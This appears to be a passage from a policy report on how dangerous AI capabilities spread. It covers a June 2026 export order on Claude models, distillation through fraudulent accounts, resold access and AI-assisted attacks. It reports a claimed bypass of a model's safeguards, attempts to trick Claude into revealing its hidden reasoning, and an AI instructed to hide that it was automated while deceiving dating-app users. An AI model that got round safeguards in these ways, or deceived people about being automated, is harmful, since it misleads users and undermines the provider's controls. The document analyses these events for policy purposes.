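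Many people cannot run models as large as those that AISI and Epoch AI tested, so the lag is longer for them. A 2025 study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models from up to a year earlier. One dangerous capability could therefore have several arrival dates: first for the company that developed it, a few months later for anyone who can rent a large server, and up to a year after the first date for someone with a gaming computer.

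Testing a model cannot show who will use it or why. A security firm checking a client's network and a gang preparing to extort the same client could run GLM-5.2 on identical servers, and the model would get stuck at the same step for both.

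## Access through online services and the June 2026 export order

People who use a closed AI model through an online service receive only its answers, so export figures, registers of open models and download counts do not include them. In June 2026 the US government treated this kind of access to an AI model as an export for the first time.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public earlier that month, with safeguards that passed questions about cyber security and biology to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5, a version without some of the safeguards, was for organisations Anthropic had invited to Project Glasswing. About 200 firms had access to it through the project by then, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

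On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that Anthropic had no feasible way to block only foreigners at short notice. Within hours, Anthropic shut off both models for every customer, including Americans.

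The government feared that users could get round Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a bypass serious enough to make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the bypass as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. According to Anthropic, this revealed a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. If Anthropic was right, the order did very little to reduce anyone's hacking ability.

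The models came back in stages:

| Date (2026) | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 12 June | General public | Invited organisations |
| From 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| From 26 June | No customers | Over 100 American companies and federal agencies |
| From 1 July | General public, with extra filters | Approved organisations |

The second stage followed a letter that exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, and the third followed the withdrawal of the whole requirement on 30 June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, interprets the result as a return to the position before the order. This is accurate about who had access, but less accurate about what they could do with it. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Anthropic told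 customers its new filters would send some routine coding and debugging to Opus 4.8. A count of Fable's users could therefore have been the same in early June and early July even though each user could do a little less with the model.

The number of people with access to a closed model can fall to zero overnight and recover just as quickly, and an annual total would not show the interruption.

### The case for calling access an export

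American export rules cover "technology" in general, including blueprints, and also apply when someone releases it to a foreigner inside the United States. The legal question is whether an online service releases technology when it answers a user's request.

The government cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets officials tell a company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

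The better argument for the order is that the model's answers might themselves be technology, which the rules define as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Working instructions for a controlled piece of attack software might meet that definition if a model gives them to a foreign user. Just Security makes a similar point about code for missile guidance, which a foreign adversary might obtain from a public model without having its weights. On this view, a ban on all foreign access could be justified as a precaution if the model's filters were too weak to stop such answers.

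The government could also cite distillation. If a foreign company can reproduce some of a model's abilities by training on enough of its answers, giving that company access is similar to handing over technology.

### The case against

A user of Fable never sees its weights, design or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the Commerce Department ruled in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release. The department had also decided, in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions ever since, and the opinions were still on the department's website in June.

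It would be odd if the mere possibility of distillation made access to a model count as an export, because the rules don't treat object code that way. Object code is the version of a program that computers run, converted from the source code that programmers write. A skilled person can sometimes work back from object code to something like the source, but giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States does not count as an export.

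The House of Representatives also seems to have assumed that officials lacked this power, because in January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to the remote use of controlled technology. The order's scope was another weakness. It relied on a power tied to military intelligence services in a few countries, but it barred people with no apparent link to them, such as a Canadian accountant.

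Under the existing rules, the case against seems stronger. The argument based on answers might justify controlling particular answers, but the letter did not identify any, or the controlled items they would help someone make. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, asked a court to strike down the order (The Next Web, 2026). The government withdrew the requirement a week later. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to a new evaluation of the risk of diversion, so the government did not concede the legal point.

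The November 2026 rule on chips for data centres that serve Chinese companies avoids the problem because it requires a licence when the chips are shipped, and shipping a chip abroad is clearly an export.

### Controls on weights and training data

Export law applies much more easily to model weights than to online access. The AI Diffusion rule of January 2025, which also contained the chip caps, would have added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the control list and exempted open weights. The Trump administration withdrew this control along with the caps.

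The exemption was hard to avoid, since nobody can license a file that anyone can download for free. But a company would have needed a licence to send its weights to a single foreign laboratory and not to publish them for the whole world, so licence figures would have covered the transfers with the fewest recipients.

Such a control also would not have covered Fable's ordinary users. Rozenshtein notes that the weights of a model served online never leave the developer's servers, so the control would mainly affect the company's foreign employees. Some of them might be the researchers needed to fix its safeguards.

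International control lists are of little use for controlling general-purpose models. Brockmann, writing for SIPRI, explains that a model might count as software or as technology. Software that the lists do not name is generally controlled only if someone "specially designed or modified" it for a controlled item. Technology has to be "required" for the item to reach its controlled level of performance. A basic learning algorithm usually fails that test because it has too many other uses.

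Officials can sometimes connect training data to a particular weapon. A large collection of ordinary photographs has no particular military purpose, but people who select, label and enlarge a set of images usually have a purpose in mind. The more specific their work, the easier it is to connect the data, and the model trained on it, to a weapon. Many arms companies prepare or commission their own data, which helps officials make the connection.

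A hypothetical model that recognises tanks in radar images and is built for one type of missile would probably need an export licence. A chatbot that can write missile software among thousands of other things might need one only under "catch-all" controls, which apply to unlisted items with certain end uses, such as chemical weapons, or military use in a country under a UN arms embargo. Licence records would therefore track specialised military models better than general ones, even if every exporter obeyed the law.

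### Account records as transfer data

If access counts as a transfer, the records of transfers are the providers' account records. These can include an email address, a payment method, an internet address and a history of requests, which is far more than a website collects when someone downloads a model. A provider can also see some of what the customer does with the model. For Fable, Anthropic requires customer data to be kept for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards.

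Researchers outside the companies see very little of this. Anthropic put Fable's reach at "hundreds of millions of people" without saying where they lived. Outsiders know roughly how many organisations had access to Mythos and the names of a few, such as Apple and Cisco. When OpenAI limited its first release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners in late June, it gave the government their names. Like SIPRI's register, such a list identifies the supplier, the recipient and the date, but it covers few recipients and is not public.

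Even with complete records, statisticians would have to decide which country to assign each user to. Suppose a French engineer in Boston works for a Japanese company and uses Claude through its account. The engineer would count toward the United States by location, France by nationality, and Japan by customer. The June order depended on nationality, which Anthropic had not needed to know before. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they now need controls to determine users' nationality. Checking every user's passport would improve the statistics but considerably reduce privacy.

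People can also use a model without an account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a studio in China whose dating apps used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people. Over two weeks, the characters talked to at least 25,000 real people. The studio instructed the model never to reveal that it was automated, though some users began to suspect. Anthropic's records would show only the studio's accounts.

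### What resold accounts hide

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so resellers sell it there instead. They open accounts with false identities or stolen cards, or use stolen access keys, and forward their customers' requests to Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

One account can hide many users. Anthropic traced a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, to an account that a reseller was using to relay messages for more than a dozen unrelated customers. Together, these customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days.

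A single user can also hide behind many accounts. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot AI secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. In one ten-day period, Moonshot allegedly relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Each account averaged under six requests per day, which would look ordinary for one person. A table of Claude users by country would have included several thousand extra people in Singapore and Japan and left out Kimi's customers.

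The number of requests per account varies so much that neither the number of accounts nor the total number of requests is a good guide to the other. At the peak of another campaign, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, accounts averaged up to about 850 exchanges a day.

The Moonshot allegation also matters for anyone testing Chinese models. 林 (2026) points out in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* that the quality of a forwarded answer partly reflects Claude's ability, so testers have to confirm which model produced it. Anyone who measured Kimi's capability lag through Moonshot's own online service might have been comparing Claude with itself. Running the published weights on separate computers avoids this problem.

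### How access becomes possession

Distillation can turn access, which a provider can cut off, into an ability that it cannot take back. A developer sends a strong model a large number of questions and saves the answers. It then trains its own model, the student, to produce similar ones. In the simplest method, the computer adjusts the student's weights to reduce this quantity:

*training error = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)*

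Each *p* is the probability that the student gives to the next token in the strong model's answer. If the student gives a token a probability of 10 per cent, that token adds 2.3 to the error. Raising the probability to 50 per cent reduces this to 0.7. Over millions of answers, the student learns to respond much as the strong model would, even to questions absent from its training data.

Answers that include the strong model's reasoning are especially useful because the student model can also learn the intermediate steps. Anthropic normally shows users only a summary of Claude's reasoning, and it accuses several companies of tricking Claude into revealing the full version. A developer can also use the strong model to grade the student's work.

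Distillation is common and often legitimate. Anthropic distils its own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. It objects to companies that distil its models secretly, through fraudulent accounts and against its terms. Osmonbekov (2026) reports that American export controls did not cover this kind of distillation, so there are no export licences to count.

GLM-5.3 is the most important example for the spread of dangerous capabilities. According to Anthropic, researchers at Z.ai turned public lists of software vulnerabilities into hacking exercises before releasing the model. They first tried to get answers from Fable but gave up because its safeguards interfered. They then switched to another American company's leading model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers. If this is correct, some hacking ability passed from a closed American model to Z.ai, and then to everyone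 who downloaded GLM-5.3. A register would record only the second transfer and list Z.ai as the original supplier.

Distillation may also spread abilities that barely appear in the answers used for training. Anthropic's research found that a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the saved exchanges contained little about either subject. This weakens the suggestion that Kimi K3 did badly at hacking because Claude's filters had kept hacking out of Kimi K3's training data. Better general reasoning should improve hacking ability, though perhaps less than direct practice would.

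### Anthropic's figures and the replies

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. MiniMax was responsible for 13 million of these. The figures in the September report were much larger:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
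| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor basis for ranking the companies. Moonshot's total is almost twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's daily average is more than three times Moonshot's.

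It is also hard to tell how fast distillation is growing. In a letter dated 10 June, described in a Reuters report carried by Euronext, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to Alibaba. That is about 640,000 a day, well under half the daily average for May to July. Alibaba may have sped up its distillation after 5 June, or Anthropic may have later linked more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba. A series that revises figures for earlier periods, as SIPRI's does, would show which explanation is right.

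The number of exchanges also does not measure how much ability a company gained, because a long solution to a programming problem and a one-word grade each count as one exchange.

The accused companies have mostly not replied in public. None of the three companies accused in February had responded when TechInformed covered the accusations. Alibaba had not responded to the Global Times in June. In September, Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek did not answer an enquiry made outside office hours. China's commerce ministry had already rejected similar accusations by American security agencies as groundless.

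Others have defended the companies. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, said that distillation was widely used and that the accusations were meant to hold China back (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Anthropic later accused SenseTime as well. In July, the White House official Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5. Several researchers objected that there was no evidence for this (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Anthropic's September report supports the general accusation against Moonshot, but the campaign it describes targeted Opus models, not Fable.

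Anthropic competes with these companies and has long supported export controls, so it has reasons to make the problem look large. Its claims are detailed enough to take seriously, and Lawfare notes that Google and OpenAI reported similar campaigns in February. But only Anthropic has the account records, so outsiders cannot check the totals or the evidence that connects an account in Singapore to a company in Beijing.

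### Recorded misuse

Counts of chips, models and users measure supply. Recorded attacks provide a rough check on those counts, because a dangerous capability that has spread widely should eventually appear in incident reports.

Company threat reports are the most detailed source. Anthropic's report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including a suspected Russian espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations. Apart from one case of distillation, all the misuse involved models weaker than Fable and Mythos. This suggests that counting access to only the best models may miss most misuse, although Fable's stronger safeguards probably drove some attackers to weaker models.

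Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new and describes them as untypical, so their number can't be used to estimate how common misuse is. A search of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states was closer to a proper count. It found about 35 biology research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Account records can also lead researchers to misidentify attackers. One group of criminals stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so anyone counting by account would have listed that company as the attacker.

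On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to closed ones. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but they were not a new kind of attack. The rise began soon after Z.ai released GLM-5.3, though the timing alone does not show that GLM-5.3 caused it.

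According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate rose nearly eightfold, from under 7 to about 52. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI.

An eightfold rise in reports does not mean eight times as many capable attackers. The number of reports depends on several things at once:

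*reports = capable people × share who attack × breaches per attacker × share discovered × reports per discovered breach*

If the number of capable people, the share of breaches discovered and the number of reports per breach all doubled, reports would rise eightfold while the number of capable people had only doubled. Reports per breach can vary widely. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals broke into a single software company and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. If every customer had reported the theft separately, that one attack would have produced about 200 reports.

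Counting only AI-assisted attacks adds another uncertain step, because a victim can rarely tell whether a person or a model wrote the code used to break in. The provider of a closed model can sometimes tell, but when an attacker runs an open model on a rented server, no model provider monitors its use. Company threat reports could therefore show less misuse simply because attackers had moved to open models.
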